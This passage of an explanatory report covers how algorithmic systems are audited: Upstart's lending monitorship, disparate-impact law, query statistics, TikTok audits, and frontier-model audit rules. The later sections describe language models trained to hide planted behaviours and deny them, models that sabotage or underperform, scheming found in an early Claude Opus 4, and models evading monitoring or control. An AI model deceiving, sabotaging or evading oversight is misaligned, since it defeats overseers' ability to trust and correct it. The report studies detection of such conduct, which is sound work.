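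The monitor searched for Upstart's equivalent of model B by removing different combinations of variables, adjusting the training settings, and retraining the model each time. It discarded any candidate that gave another group a new gap large enough to trigger a search. Most candidates lost too much accuracy or did not improve the ratios, but Relman Colfax described two in detail.

| Compared with Upstart's model | Model 2 | Model 4 |
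|---|---|---|
| **Increase in prediction error** | 4.8 points | 15.3 points |
| **Approval ratios** | Better for Black and Hispanic applicants | At least 0.90 for every group tested |
| **Applicants accepting loans** | 3.7% more | 10.5% more |
| **Expected profit for banks and investors** | 3.6% less | 12.2% less |

Upstart would have earned more in fees under either model, while its partners would have borne the expected loss. The profit estimates probably make the alternatives look worse than they were, because the monitor had to treat the current model's predictions as true. The monitor's other tests suggested that the current model predicted too many defaults. Model 2 was as good as the current model at identifying borrowers who would default.

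In testimony to Congress, Upstart's chief executive, Girouard (2021), argued that more accurate models approve more people, especially Black and Hispanic applicants. He was comparing Upstart's model with traditional ones. The CFPB's no-action letter required a similar comparison, with a hypothetical model that used ordinary credit data and no machine learning. Upstart's model could be more inclusive than a traditional one and still less inclusive than Model 2, so the result of a fairness test can depend on which model the tester chooses for comparison.

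Upstart had updated its own model before the monitor, Relman Colfax, finished, so it never had to decide whether to use Model 2. Relman Colfax instead recommended a method for testing future versions of Upstart's model.

### How much accuracy must a lender give up?

Upstart accepted most of that method. It adopted the 0.90 threshold for large gaps, proxy tests modelled on the monitor's, and a search for alternative models whenever a gap was large. But it rejected the monitor's standard for deciding whether an alternative was accurate enough.

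The monitor, Relman Colfax, used the uncertainty in Upstart's own measurements to decide which alternative models were acceptable. If Upstart tested its model on new batches of data, there was a 68% chance that the average error would fall within 10 points of the reported figure. Relman Colfax accepted an alternative if its average error was also within that range, reasoning that Upstart had implicitly accepted any result in the range when it chose to use its model. Model 2 met this standard, but Model 4 did not.

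Upstart instead compared two models on the same batches and measured the difference directly, as in the invented example. It said its business depended on the most accurate predictions possible, because banks and investors would take their money elsewhere if loans did worse than expected.

Upstart's method is better at showing which model is more accurate, because a difficult batch affects both models alike, but it doesn't show whether the difference in accuracy matters. The monitor examined this by training two models on loans made before December 2018 and testing them on loans from early 2019. The less discriminatory model had been 8.9 points worse on the earlier data but was only 0.4 points worse on the new loans, and it did better in two of five batches. The result is suggestive at best, because the experiment used a simplified model and some information from later loans had influenced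 the choice of variables.

The monitor's standard also has a weakness, because the range shrinks as a lender tests on more batches. It was 10 points with five batches and would have been about 5 with fifteen, so a lender could disqualify alternatives by testing more, even though they would cost the business no more. Some lenders avoid this by setting a fixed limit in advance, such as a 5% fall in a standard measure of accuracy. Upstart didn't usually think an update worth making unless it cut the error by at least one point. That practice weakens the case for rejecting an alternative over a loss of less than a point, but Model 2's loss was nearly five times that.

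Upstart's strict position would make a search for alternatives almost pointless. Engineers optimise a model for a chosen measure, so an alternative will usually do slightly worse on it. Relman Colfax warned that a testing programme that rejects every such alternative risks becoming "window-dressing". Relman Colfax's own standard was imperfect, but some alternatives would have met it.

Upstart said it had developed a different search technique, adversarial debiasing, in which a second model detects gaps in the first model's decisions and feeds back corrections during training. It claimed the technique could substantially reduce approval gaps, but the monitor did not verify this. Upstart planned to use it mainly when a group's ratio was below 0.80, citing its operating costs. The company also proposed a special programme offering lower rates to disadvantaged applicants, identified by neighbourhood.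 The monitor and the two groups declined to work on or endorse the programme, but took no position on its merits.

The contract could not settle the dispute. If Upstart refused a recommendation, the groups could end the contract and then sue, but they had agreed not to ask a court to enforce its testing terms. The monitorship ended in March 2024 with the dispute unresolved. A lender with a paper scorecard could have had the same dispute, because it too might have to give up a little accuracy to narrow the gap.

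### The federal retreat from disparate impact

Upstart and its monitor did agree that the law could require a lender to adopt a less discriminatory alternative. Federal policy has since moved away from that position. The *Fair Lending Report of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau 2024* cites the April 2025 executive order "Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy" among the orders behind a significant shift in the bureau's priorities. In November 2025 the bureau proposed removing disparate impact from Regulation B.

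The CFPB adopted the proposal in April 2026, although most of the about 64,500 comments opposed it, according to Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026). The rule, in force since July, also restricts special credit programmes for disadvantaged groups, the kind Upstart had proposed. The National Consumer Law Center's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections* (2026) says that for-profit lenders can now hardly offer these programmes.

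The CFPB's main argument rests on the wording of the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which forbids discrimination "on the basis of" traits such as race. According to KPMG's *CFPB Final Rules* (2026), the bureau reads those words as referring to the reason for an action, not its effects. The bureau also notes that the Supreme Court has not allowed disparate-impact claims under every discrimination law. The law firm Winthrop & Weinstine says in *CFPB Finalizes Rule to Eliminate Disparate Impact from Regulation B* (2026) that banks stand to gain from lower compliance costs and fewer lawsuits.

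Opponents of the rule object that it now lets lenders use neutral-looking practices that harm a protected group without having to justify them. The Upstart case supports this objection. The monitor found a large approval gap and a model that would have reduced it, but no evidence of intent and no close proxy for race. Under a rule that covers only intentional discrimination, Upstart would have no duty to look for that model.

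The same case also shows why lenders wanted a change. After three years of expert work, neither side could say with confidence how much accuracy a court would expect Upstart to give up. But regulators could have reduced that uncertainty by setting a standard, and Upstart, the monitor and both advocacy groups had jointly asked them for guidance on when a lender should adopt an alternative.

The change may also leave examiners with the test that is harder to apply to learned models. Examiners can see an approval gap in a lender's decisions without looking inside the model. Using a close proxy for race still counts as intentional discrimination under the approach the monitor followed, but the monitor could not rule out proxies formed inside the model.

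Lenders can still face disparate impact claims under the Fair Housing Act, which covers mortgages and home improvement loans. The Supreme Court held in 2015 that the Act allows these claims, and the CFPB's rule cannot change that. State laws against credit discrimination also remain in force. Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026) points out that courts may also reject the CFPB's reading of the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. A lender that stops testing its credit card model could therefore face a claim later.

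### What the public still can't see

Relman Colfax, Upstart's monitor, produced more specific findings than a New York hiring audit could. Besides calculating ratios, it had loan records and could retrain the model, which let it examine whether the gap was avoidable and what would be lost by narrowing it. Finding Model 2 did not require interpreting the model's internal calculations.

Relman Colfax nevertheless withheld some of the most useful numbers for confidentiality. It disclosed that Black applicants' approval ratio was below 0.90, but not the ratio itself, which could have been 0.89 or 0.60. New York's law makes employers publish that kind of figure. Relman Colfax also withheld the total error of Upstart's model, so readers can't tell whether Model 2's extra 4.8 points were a trivial or serious increase.

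The safeguards for Upstart's data also slowed the work. The contract called for a report every four months, but the monitor published only three after its initial one. It said the safeguards made testing much more laborious than it would have been for Upstart itself or for a regulator working in confidence. Relman Colfax doubted that many other companies would have shared as much.

The monitor and the parties recommended that regulators publish the testing methods they use and that researchers get access to sensitive lending data in secure systems. They also wanted public records of each personal loan, car loan, student loan and credit card, like those that already exist for mortgages. Outsiders could then measure approval gaps without a lender's consent, but they would still need access to the lender's training data to find out whether another model could narrow those gaps.

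## How does an auditor's access change what can be found?

An auditor who can only query a system can measure how often it fails on the inputs tried and can disprove some of a company's claims. Records, training data and white-box access (permission to inspect a model's internals) may let the auditor find out why it fails. Researchers have tested how much each kind of access helps by hiding known flaws in language models. Searching the training data, retraining the model and using cleverer queries have helped, but tools that read the internals have given mixed results.

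### What queries alone can establish

Suppose an auditor sends a system *n* randomly chosen inputs and sees no failures. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of such a clean run is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05) ÷ n ≈ 3 ÷ n

After 3,000 tests without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is 3 ÷ 3,000, or 0.1%. A chatbot that answers 10 million questions a day could still fail 10,000 times a day. To lower the bound to one in a million, the auditor would need 3 million tests without a failure.

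The bound also covers only inputs like those tested. If a flaw appears only when a user mentions a certain company, and none of the 3,000 tests mentions that company, the tests provide no evidence about the flaw. An auditor can read a hand-written scorecard and look for such a condition directly. With a learned representation, nobody can list the conditions the model has picked up, so the auditor has to sample. A system may also behave differently during testing.

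A comparison between groups needs enough people in each. Suppose a hiring tool selects 40% of one group and 32% of another, an impact ratio of 0.80. To have an 80% chance of detecting the gap at the usual 5% significance level, an auditor needs:

n per group = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.40 × 0.60 + 0.32 × 0.68) ÷ (0.40 − 0.32)²

= 7.84 × 0.4576 ÷ 0.0064 ≈ 560

If the gap were four points instead of eight, the auditor would need about 2,300 people per group. With 100 per group, the auditor would detect the eight-point gap about 22% of the time. These figures are the same for a scorecard and a neural network. The Hartford's New York audits covered 140 and 136 applications in total.

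Cen and Alur propose treating every audit as a statistical test of this kind, with the starting assumption serving as the legal presumption. A company benefits from supplying little data if the law presumes that its tool is fair and the auditor must show otherwise, but missing data count against the company if it must show that any gap is small. Regulators would first settle the claim to be tested, the presumption and the acceptable rate of error, and could then work out what evidence the auditor needs. The system's outputs may be enough to test a claim about selection rates, but testing a claim that engineers followed good practice requires documents. The method is less helpful for flaws nobody has thought of, because the auditor has no hypothesis to test.

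### How limited or altered records distort an audit

Zaccour and colleagues measured how audit results change when auditors receive poor data. They trained one model to predict which people on parole in Georgia would reoffend and another to predict which low-income New Yorkers had public health insurance. They then simulated audits for racial gaps, repeatedly degrading the data and comparing the results with an audit of the full data.

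| What the auditor received | Effect on the measured gap |
|---|---|
| **Group totals with random noise added for privacy** | Usually accurate, but unreliable for small samples with heavy noise |
| **1,000 parole records, when the true gap was 7 points** | Wrong direction in more than 10% of samples |
| **500 parole records, same gap** | Wrong direction in 25% of samples |
| **Records without an important input** | Large gaps looked smaller |
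| **Synthetic records that imitate real ones** | Real gaps looked smaller or disappeared |
| **Real records without the model's predictions** | Reliable if the auditor trained a copy of the model, but this took about 160% more parole data |

The synthetic data are the most worrying, because one generator, PrivBayes, made the models look fair whether the real gap was small or large. Zaccour and colleagues report that Deloitte, one of the main auditors of EU platforms, has presented synthetic data as a workable audit tool. A regulator that accepted such data to protect privacy could clear a discriminatory model. Noisy group totals would also protect privacy, with much less risk of error.

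Auditors can see that a sample is small, but may not notice a missing input unless they know what the model normally uses. The models in these experiments used named inputs, so none of the errors came from embeddings. An auditor checking a written formula against the same records would have had similar trouble.

### Outside audits of TikTok

Researchers without a platform's cooperation often create test accounts, operate them with software and record what appears. In *Auditing Algorithmic Explanations of Social Media Feeds*, Mousavi, Gummadi and Zannettou examined the reasons TikTok gives users for showing them a video. Solarova and colleagues cite this study for TikTok's false "You commented on similar videos" explanations. The accounts' histories were enough to disprove those explanations, but it is much harder to find out from outside why TikTok showed the videos.

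*Auditing Algorithmic Personalization in TikTok Comment Sections* (2026) provides good evidence that a feed can follow a sensitive trait that the user never stated. The researchers trained 20 accounts to behave like left-leaning or right-leaning users, partly by searching for accounts such as "foxnews", and 17 passed a check that the training had worked. On average, 45% of the videos recommended to the left-leaning accounts leaned left and 5% leaned right. For the right-leaning accounts, 41% leaned right and 6% leaned left. These averages leave out the three accounts that failed the check, so they somewhat overstate how reliably TikTok infers a user's politics.

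*Towards an Automated Framework to Audit Youth Safety on TikTok* (2025) compared the comments shown to youth and adult accounts and found almost no difference in toxicity. The median toxicity score was 0.03 for both, and 95% of scores were below 0.3. Researchers commonly set the threshold for a toxic comment at about 0.5 to 0.7. The result could mean that toxic comments are rare for everyone, or that youth accounts get no extra protection from them.

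Test accounts can also show whether a control works and reveal problems that an auditor would miss by only confirming that it exists. Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026) found in *When 'For You' Isn't for You* that marking videos "Not Interested" was the most effective explicit way to remove a topic from a feed, but that TikTok had made the option hard to find in its interface. When accounts stopped using it, the unwanted topic came to dominate many of their feeds again.

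KInIT, the Slovak institute where Solarova works, warns in *Algorithmic Audits on TikTok* that the results of outside audits are hard to replicate and quickly go out of date. It recommends running long-term studies, using the same methods on several platforms, and making test accounts behave more like real people.

An outsider also sees only the combined result of several systems. Meßmer and Degeling (2023), in *Auditing Recommender Systems*, explain that TikTok first scans a new video for prohibited material, then shows it to a small number of users, and only later has enough data to decide which other users it suits. If an outside auditor's test account receives a video about self-harm, the auditor can't tell whether the scan missed the video or the recommender chose it for that account. TikTok could probably tell from its own logs. An outsider would have the same problem with a platform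 that used hand-written rules at each stage.

### Searching for a planted flaw

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) makes the best-known case for deeper access. It compares a black-box audit to judging software without reading or changing its source code. With white-box access, auditors can calculate which changes to an input would push a model towards failure, instead of guessing. They can also examine the model's parts separately and fine-tune it (train it a little further) to see whether it has harmful abilities it doesn't normally show. The paper also argues for giving auditors documents, training data and the results of internal tests.

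Researchers have since tested parts of this argument with auditing games, in which one team trains a language model to have a flaw and auditors who don't know what it is try to find it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of four human teams discovered the hidden objective in a 2025 game run by Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders* describes the audited model as a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a single motivation behind dozens of odd habits, such as putting chocolate in every recipe and asking for tips.

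People can play this auditing game only once, so Bricken, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, had AI agents play it. A single agent won 13% of the time. Pooling the findings of many agents run in parallel raised the rate to 42%. Tools for reading the model's internals and searching its training data were key to winning. The researchers had used the same game while developing the agents, so the agents might do worse on an unfamiliar one.

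Anthropic later noted that the earlier interpretability tools, which translate a model's internal numbers into something people can read, had worked by helping auditors trace odd behaviour back to the training data. An outside auditor who received the weights but not the data might therefore get much less from these tools.

In AuditBench, a much larger test, Sheshadri and colleagues planted 14 behaviours, such as flattery, invented citations and a secret preference for Russia's interests, in 56 versions of the language model Llama 3.3 70B. They also trained the models not to admit to them. An AI investigator could chat with each model and use one additional set of tools. It then made ten guesses at the planted behaviour, and succeeded if any of them was right. The researchers ran the investigator 16 times for each combination of model and tool set.

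| Tool added to ordinary chat | Access needed | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| **None** | Black-box | 35.5% |
| **Continuing raw text, with openings written by a second model** | Black-box | 58.0% |
| **Writing the user's next message, with help from a second model** | Black-box | 53.2% |
| **Continuing an answer that the auditor has begun, with help from a second model** | Black-box | 51.6% |
| **Altering the internals to make the model more honest** | White-box | 22.3% |

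The best tools were black-box, but using them required more access than a public chat window provides. For instance, an auditor can have a model continue raw text only if they can remove the usual chat format. A company that gives auditors only its customer product could therefore prevent them from using the most productive kind of query. The same three methods gave no improvement when the investigator had to write its own openings, so the gain came mainly from the variety of inputs.

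White-box tools helped with some models. The five tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% when the researchers had planted the behaviour using documents that described it and had used the weaker of two methods to prevent confessions. With the stronger method, the tools made the investigator slightly worse. The "honesty" tool was harmful because models often gave false confessions, which the investigator wasted time on.

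The investigator caused some of the failures because it often ignored useful tools or misread their output. Sheshadri and colleagues used Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, as the investigator and expect more capable ones to need less help. The planted behaviours may also have been unusually easy to find, because narrow retraining tends to leave clear traces in a model's internals.

Two other experiments with black-box access had different results. Sheshadri and colleagues mention a 2025 game in which black-box access was not enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed. But in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), an Anthropic researcher had two hours to sort five models, three of which had learned to sabotage the company's work. Using an automated auditor's reports on about 2,100 test conversations, the researcher classified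 all five correctly.

The automated auditor flagged only one of the three saboteurs. It usually recognised sabotage in individual conversations, but its overall averages and summary did not show these cases. The researcher found them by reading the highest-scoring conversations, so in this case the audit depended more on an expert's time than on deeper access. The saboteurs did not try to hide, so the result is weak evidence about subtler flaws.

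*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) provides the clearest recent support for Casper and colleagues. It reports that a fine-tuning method, which requires permission to retrain the model, worked on all seven AuditBench models tested. The researchers had first screened 13 models and kept those that showed the planted behaviour in more than half of their answers to suitable prompts, and much more often than an ordinary model. The method therefore succeeded on strong, clear flaws, and the six excluded models might have been harder.

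### What interpretability tools can show in 2026

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, May 2026) introduced the newest widely used tool, the natural language autoencoder. The tool has two parts, both adapted from the model under study. The first turns the model's activations (the numbers it computes as it processes text) into a short English description. The second tries to rebuild the activations from that description alone. Training rewards the first part when the rebuilt numbers are close to the originals.

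The descriptions can give an auditor a lead that the model's answers don't. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes switched languages for no apparent reason. The descriptions suggested that the model was treating an English-speaking user as Russian, which led researchers to faulty training examples in which someone had translated the question but not the answer. The researchers again needed the training data to find the cause.

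In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) tested whether a tool that describes a model's activations in words could uncover information the model contains but can't readily output. They asked a small model, Qwen3-8B, to identify a writer's native language, a blogger's age group or the period of a book. It was nearly always more accurate when given descriptions of its own activations than when given the text itself. A similar tool could help an auditor find proxies, such as native language standing in for national origin, but it wouldn't show whether a model uses them.

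Showing what caused a decision is harder. Bazzani and Mossing also gave Qwen multiple-choice questions with a misleading hint and tried to tell from the tool's descriptions whether the hint had caused a wrong answer. Several changes to the tool improved its results on most tests, but not on this one. The descriptions also often contain false statements. Brief extra training made them more accurate, but longer training made them vague.

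Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that such errors result from how the autoencoder is trained. The second part needs only enough information to tell one set of activations from another. If the first part always writes "the user is angry" when a message contains many capital letters, the second part could learn to rebuild the activations from that phrase even if the model represents nothing about anger. Šekrst and Geld fear that regulators will treat the descriptions as testimony, or take the absence of an incriminating one as proof of innocence.

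Their argument shows that good reconstruction doesn't guarantee a true description, but not that the descriptions are usually false. Researchers can check a description by changing the activations and watching the model's output. In one test, they edited a description so that a planned rhyme became "mouse" instead of "rabbit", then altered the activations to match. The model ended its line with "mouse" about half the time, which is evidence that the activations influenced the rhyme. To run a test like this, an auditor would need permission to change the model's internals as well as read them.

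*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) tested interpretability tools on faults that nobody had planted. In one case, the model Gemma misstated the range of a short random-number function in 26 of 30 answers. The names of the function's inputs, "max" and "min", caused the mistake. When the researchers renamed them "a" and "b", Gemma made the mistake in one of 30 answers.

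Karvonen and colleagues asked an AI agent to predict whether particular edits to a prompt would change a model's behaviour. The agent did no better with any of three interpretability tools, including natural language autoencoders, than with the conversation alone. The tools usually detected both the relevant input and the behaviour, but almost never identified the input as the cause. The researchers did not let the agent run the edited prompts, since that would have revealed the answer. An auditor with black-box access can run them, and a full investigation by the researchers' automated system cost about $1 to $2. Experiments on inputs are currently the better way to find out what causes a particular output.

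An auditor may also receive a retrained copy of a model when the company's interpretability tool was built for the original. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) estimates that building a new tool for each copy would cost more than the audit. The researchers applied existing tools to 12 copies trained to hint at a secret word without saying it. The tools' descriptions named the word at 14% to 27% of the positions in the text. An auditor could therefore reuse a tool on a modified model, at least to look for something that appears throughout a conversation.

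### The case against deeper access

The strongest objection is that a model's weights could be stolen. Anyone who copies them can run the model without the company's safeguards, and each additional person with access creates another opportunity for theft. Casper and colleagues acknowledge this risk and propose three protections. Auditors could run their analyses through an interface that prevents them from copying the weights, work in a secure room on the company's premises, or accept legal duties like those that bind auditors in other industries. The interface would allow gradient calculations, fine-tuning and most interpretability work, so an auditor would lose little by not holding the weights.

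Companies also want to protect trade secrets. Google told the EU in 2021 that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system than direct access to its source code, such as testing its inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated and point out that Google was lobbying on the draft AI Act. The AuditBench results partly support Google's claim, but auditors won the 2025 game by tracing behaviour to training data, which counts against it. As with platform data, companies could protect their secrets with confidentiality agreements instead of refusing access.

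Bazzani and Mossing say that natural language autoencoders take too much computation to apply to every word of a long conversation, so an auditor must choose which parts to examine. Cen and Alur say that regulators can't design a new procedure for every model's internals, and they conclude that auditors often don't need full access to everything involved in building a model. That is reasonable for routine checks such as selection rates, where the internals would add little, but not for a search for unknown flaws in a model that millions of people use.

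Finally, deeper access can create false confidence. An auditor who has inspected the weights may sound more authoritative than one who has sent 3,000 queries, even if the inspection tool would have missed a flaw. Casper and colleagues recommend that auditors disclose their access and methods so that readers can judge the result. Auditors could also test their tools on models with planted flaws and publish how many the tools missed. This would give regulators an estimate of the tools' error rate, although the tools might miss more of the flaws that arise naturally.

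## What are outside assessors of frontier models allowed to see?

Outside assessors of frontier models mostly see what the developer agrees to show them, because as of December 2026 no EU or US law in force requires a developer to have a frontier model audited. The Digital Services Act's audit duty will apply to ChatGPT in January 2027, and Illinois will require yearly audits of the largest developers from 2028. Some voluntary agreements have let assessors test a model without its safeguards, a kind of access that neither audit law mentions.

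### Powers and duties in the EU, California and New York

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, covers general-purpose models directly. Developers of the most capable ones must evaluate them for systemic risks, but they may do the testing themselves. Article 91 lets the European Commission demand documents. Under Article 92, the Commission can also evaluate a model if the documents aren't enough to determine whether the developer complies, or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk. It can appoint independent experts and request access to the model through a query interface or other technical means, including source code.

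An expert appointed this way works for the regulator, much as a bank examiner does. However, the Commission is not required to use this power, so a developer could release and retire a model without any outside evaluation.

Companies that sign the EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, promise to have qualified independent evaluators test models that carry systemic risk. They can skip this if the model is about as safe as one already assessed, or if they searched for qualified evaluators and found none. The second exception could apply often while few organisations have the necessary skills.

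California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, rely on disclosure. Both require large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. California also requires them to disclose how much outside evaluators helped assess a new model, so a developer could comply by reporting that none did. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* notes that Illinois's audit requirement has "no analog in California or New York law".

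| | Independent audit | Who chooses the assessor | Access | What the public gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **EU AI Act** | Not required; the Commission may evaluate a model | The Commission | Queries or other technical means, including source code, if the Commission asks | No set publication |
| **EU Code of Practice** | External tests, with exceptions | The developer | Whatever is adequate for the tests | Summaries, where necessary |
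| **California and New York** | Not required | The developer, if it uses one | None guaranteed | Safety framework and summaries of risk assessments |
| **Illinois, from 2028** | Every year | The developer | "All materials reasonably necessary" | Summary and redacted report |
| **Digital Services Act, for ChatGPT** | Every year | OpenAI | Data, IT systems, testing environments, staff and premises | Report without its confidential parts |

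### Illinois and the developer's own standard

Illinois became the first state to require outside audits of frontier developers when Governor JB Pritzker signed its law on 6 July 2026, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three state laws now amount to a national standard because developers release the same models across the country.

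The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires audits of developers that have more than $500 million in yearly revenue and train a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model evading control, a cyberattack or serious crime committed without human oversight, or expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.

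From January 2028, these developers must each write, publish and follow a framework that describes, among other things, how they set thresholds for dangerous capabilities, secure unreleased model weights and manage risks from using their models internally. An auditor checks their compliance every year. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, says the companies have to show that they meet their own standards.

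Suppose a developer commits in its framework to extra safeguards for any model that answers more than 60% of a set of expert questions about dangerous viruses. The auditor can confirm that the developer ran the test and that the model scored 55%, but the law doesn't clearly require the auditor to assess whether 60% was a sensible threshold. Facebook's auditor similarly accepted the company's definition of a frequent offender. A threshold in a hand-written rule would raise the same problem.

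Independent criteria exist. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) assessed the frameworks of 12 AI companies against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in other high-risk industries. An Illinois auditor could use a list like this when recommending improvements, but the law would not require the developer to meet it.

The audit covers compliance with all of Section 10, which also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. If a developer writes that its model gives no meaningful help with weapons, a thorough auditor would want to know whether that is true and might need to test the model. But the law excuses statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, so a less thorough auditor could check only that the developer had some grounds for the claim.

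Section 15 requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 72 hours, but the audit does not cover that section. One such incident is a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. The auditor will check the developer's procedures for handling incidents but has no clear mandate to check that the developer reported every incident. This omission is strange because incident records are among the few data on how a model has misbehaved.

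The law's wording on access is also weaker than the EU's. It guarantees "materials", including unredacted versions of published documents, but doesn't mention queries, tests or weights. The materials might be only the developer's own descriptions and test results. An auditor could argue that access to the model is reasonably necessary, but the developer can reply that the auditor's job is to check compliance with a framework. To protect secrets, the developer may restrict note-taking and copying and require the auditor to read everything on its premises. These limits make theft less likely but make it harder for anyone to check the auditor's conclusions later.

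The developer chooses and pays the auditor. Neither can have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The audit provision doesn't limit how many years a developer can keep the same auditor. It also doesn't prevent a developer from replacing an auditor that criticized it, as X did in the EU.

The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it. The state's emergency management agency and attorney general also get the redacted copy. They can request access to the report, but this access is also described as "with redactions". Another provision exempts unredacted reports held by officials from public records requests. The drafters therefore seem to have expected officials to obtain some unredacted reports, but the audit provision doesn't specify how.

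The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins. For a developer with $500 million in revenue, the first penalty would be at most 0.2% of revenue, compared with the Digital Services Act's maximum of 6%, or $30 million.

### When ChatGPT's first audit is due

The European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine on 31 August 2026. OpenAI had reported about 120.4 million monthly EU users of ChatGPT's search function for the six months to September 2025 (Euronews, 2025), and that number had grown by almost a third by the designation.

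Under the European Commission's audit rules, the first audit covers a period that begins four months after a company is notified of its designation. The auditor must finish the report within a year of that date, so ChatGPT's first audit report is due around the start of 2028. The public version may not appear until spring 2028.

It is unclear how much of ChatGPT the Digital Services Act covers, so it is also unclear how much the audit covers. The European Commission says in *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act* that it can now investigate the functions behind the service and, "where applicable, any related system". Vermeulen and Lemoine find no sign that the designation decision separates ChatGPT's functions. They contrast this with Snapchat, which the Commission designated for its social network but not its messaging.

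A strict division between search and chat would be hard to apply. The underlying model affects which sources ChatGPT uses, so an auditor can hardly assess the search function without studying the model too. But someone might talk to ChatGPT for two hours about feeling suicidal without triggering a search. If the chat function doesn't count as a related system, the auditor could leave that conversation out, even though mental well-being is one of the risks the Act covers.

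The auditor's powers are much less in doubt. OpenAI must explain its relevant algorithmic systems and how they interact. The auditor must judge whether OpenAI's risk assessment was appropriate, and compare how OpenAI dealt with each risk before and after introducing a safeguard. An auditor could test a safeguard against false election information by asking ChatGPT the same 1,000 questions with and without it. The rules don't require that particular test, and first-round auditors of other services often accepted documents instead.

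A new model behind ChatGPT could also count as a feature that needs its own risk assessment before launch, so the auditor should ask whether OpenAI treated each model change that way.

OpenAI has announced that companies will be able to place ads in ChatGPT across Europe, according to Vermeulen and Lemoine, and it will have to publish a repository of those ads. A person's chats may reveal an illness or a religion far more directly than their viewing history, so an auditor who checks only the explicit targeting rules could miss more than earlier auditors who did the same.

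### Assessments by agreement

Specialist organisations already test frontier models before or soon after release. The developer typically decides what they get.

METR, an American non-profit that measures what AI agents can do, assessed OpenAI's GPT-5 before its release in August 2025. OpenAI gave METR access to the model, some of its reasoning traces (the steps a model writes out before it answers) and responses to a checklist of questions about training. METR estimated that GPT-5 had a 50% chance of completing software tasks that take a person about two hours and 17 minutes. It concluded that the model was unlikely to cause a catastrophe by speeding up AI research, copying itself out of its developer's control or sabotaging AI companies.

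The checklist mattered because a company can train a model to write harmless-looking reasoning, which would make the traces poor evidence. METR had to rely on OpenAI's answers about whether it had done this. METR also disclosed in *Details about METR's evaluation of OpenAI GPT-5* (2025) that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the text. The rules for EU platform audits forbid this kind of control by requiring the auditor to write the report "without interference from the audited provider".

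Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, examined an early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 in 2025. It found so much scheming and deception that it advised Anthropic not to deploy that version, even inside the company. Anthropic published the advice in the model's system card, a document that describes a model's tests and risks, and said it had since largely fixed an underlying fault. Early access gave Anthropic time to act on the finding, but Apollo's result could not confirm that the fix had worked, because Apollo had assessed a version that customers never used.

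The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, had unusually deep access to test OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra with their safeguards off. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 2026) reports that both models, unaided, broke into the institute's hardest simulated company network in every completed run. The network was hardened and had no deliberately planted way in. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had never succeeded. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was $168 a run.

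The simulation was easier than a real attack because no defenders were responding and a setup error gave the models more initial access than the institute had intended. The result is still strong evidence of a dangerous capability, and the institute believes it supports OpenAI's decision to rate both models "Critical" for cyber risk.

With the safeguards on, a refusal could have hidden this ability. The test therefore indicates what someone could do if they stole the weights or found a way around the safeguards. It doesn't show how often an ordinary customer could get the same help. To measure that, an assessor has to attack the version that the company sells. A law that guarantees only "materials" doesn't guarantee that assessors can run either test.

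### Evaluators inside the companies

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that AI companies have "embedded evaluators", outsiders who work inside the company with access like an employee's. The essay argued that developers must slow the growth of their models' capabilities so that work on preventing harm can keep up.

According to the essay, as quoted in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026), Anthropic already publishes hundreds of pages about its models' risks, but "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". An evaluator who can read internal messages and watch a training run may notice a problem that no document mentions. Such access would have helped METR, which had to ask OpenAI how it had trained GPT-5.

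Embedded evaluators have since started work at Anthropic. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, proposes legislation with five parts:

- developers would have to assess their models' risks;
- outsiders would test the models and audit the developers;
- evaluators would work inside the companies;
- speed limits would prevent AI from fully taking over the development of its successors;
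- government and industry would control the overall pace of progress.

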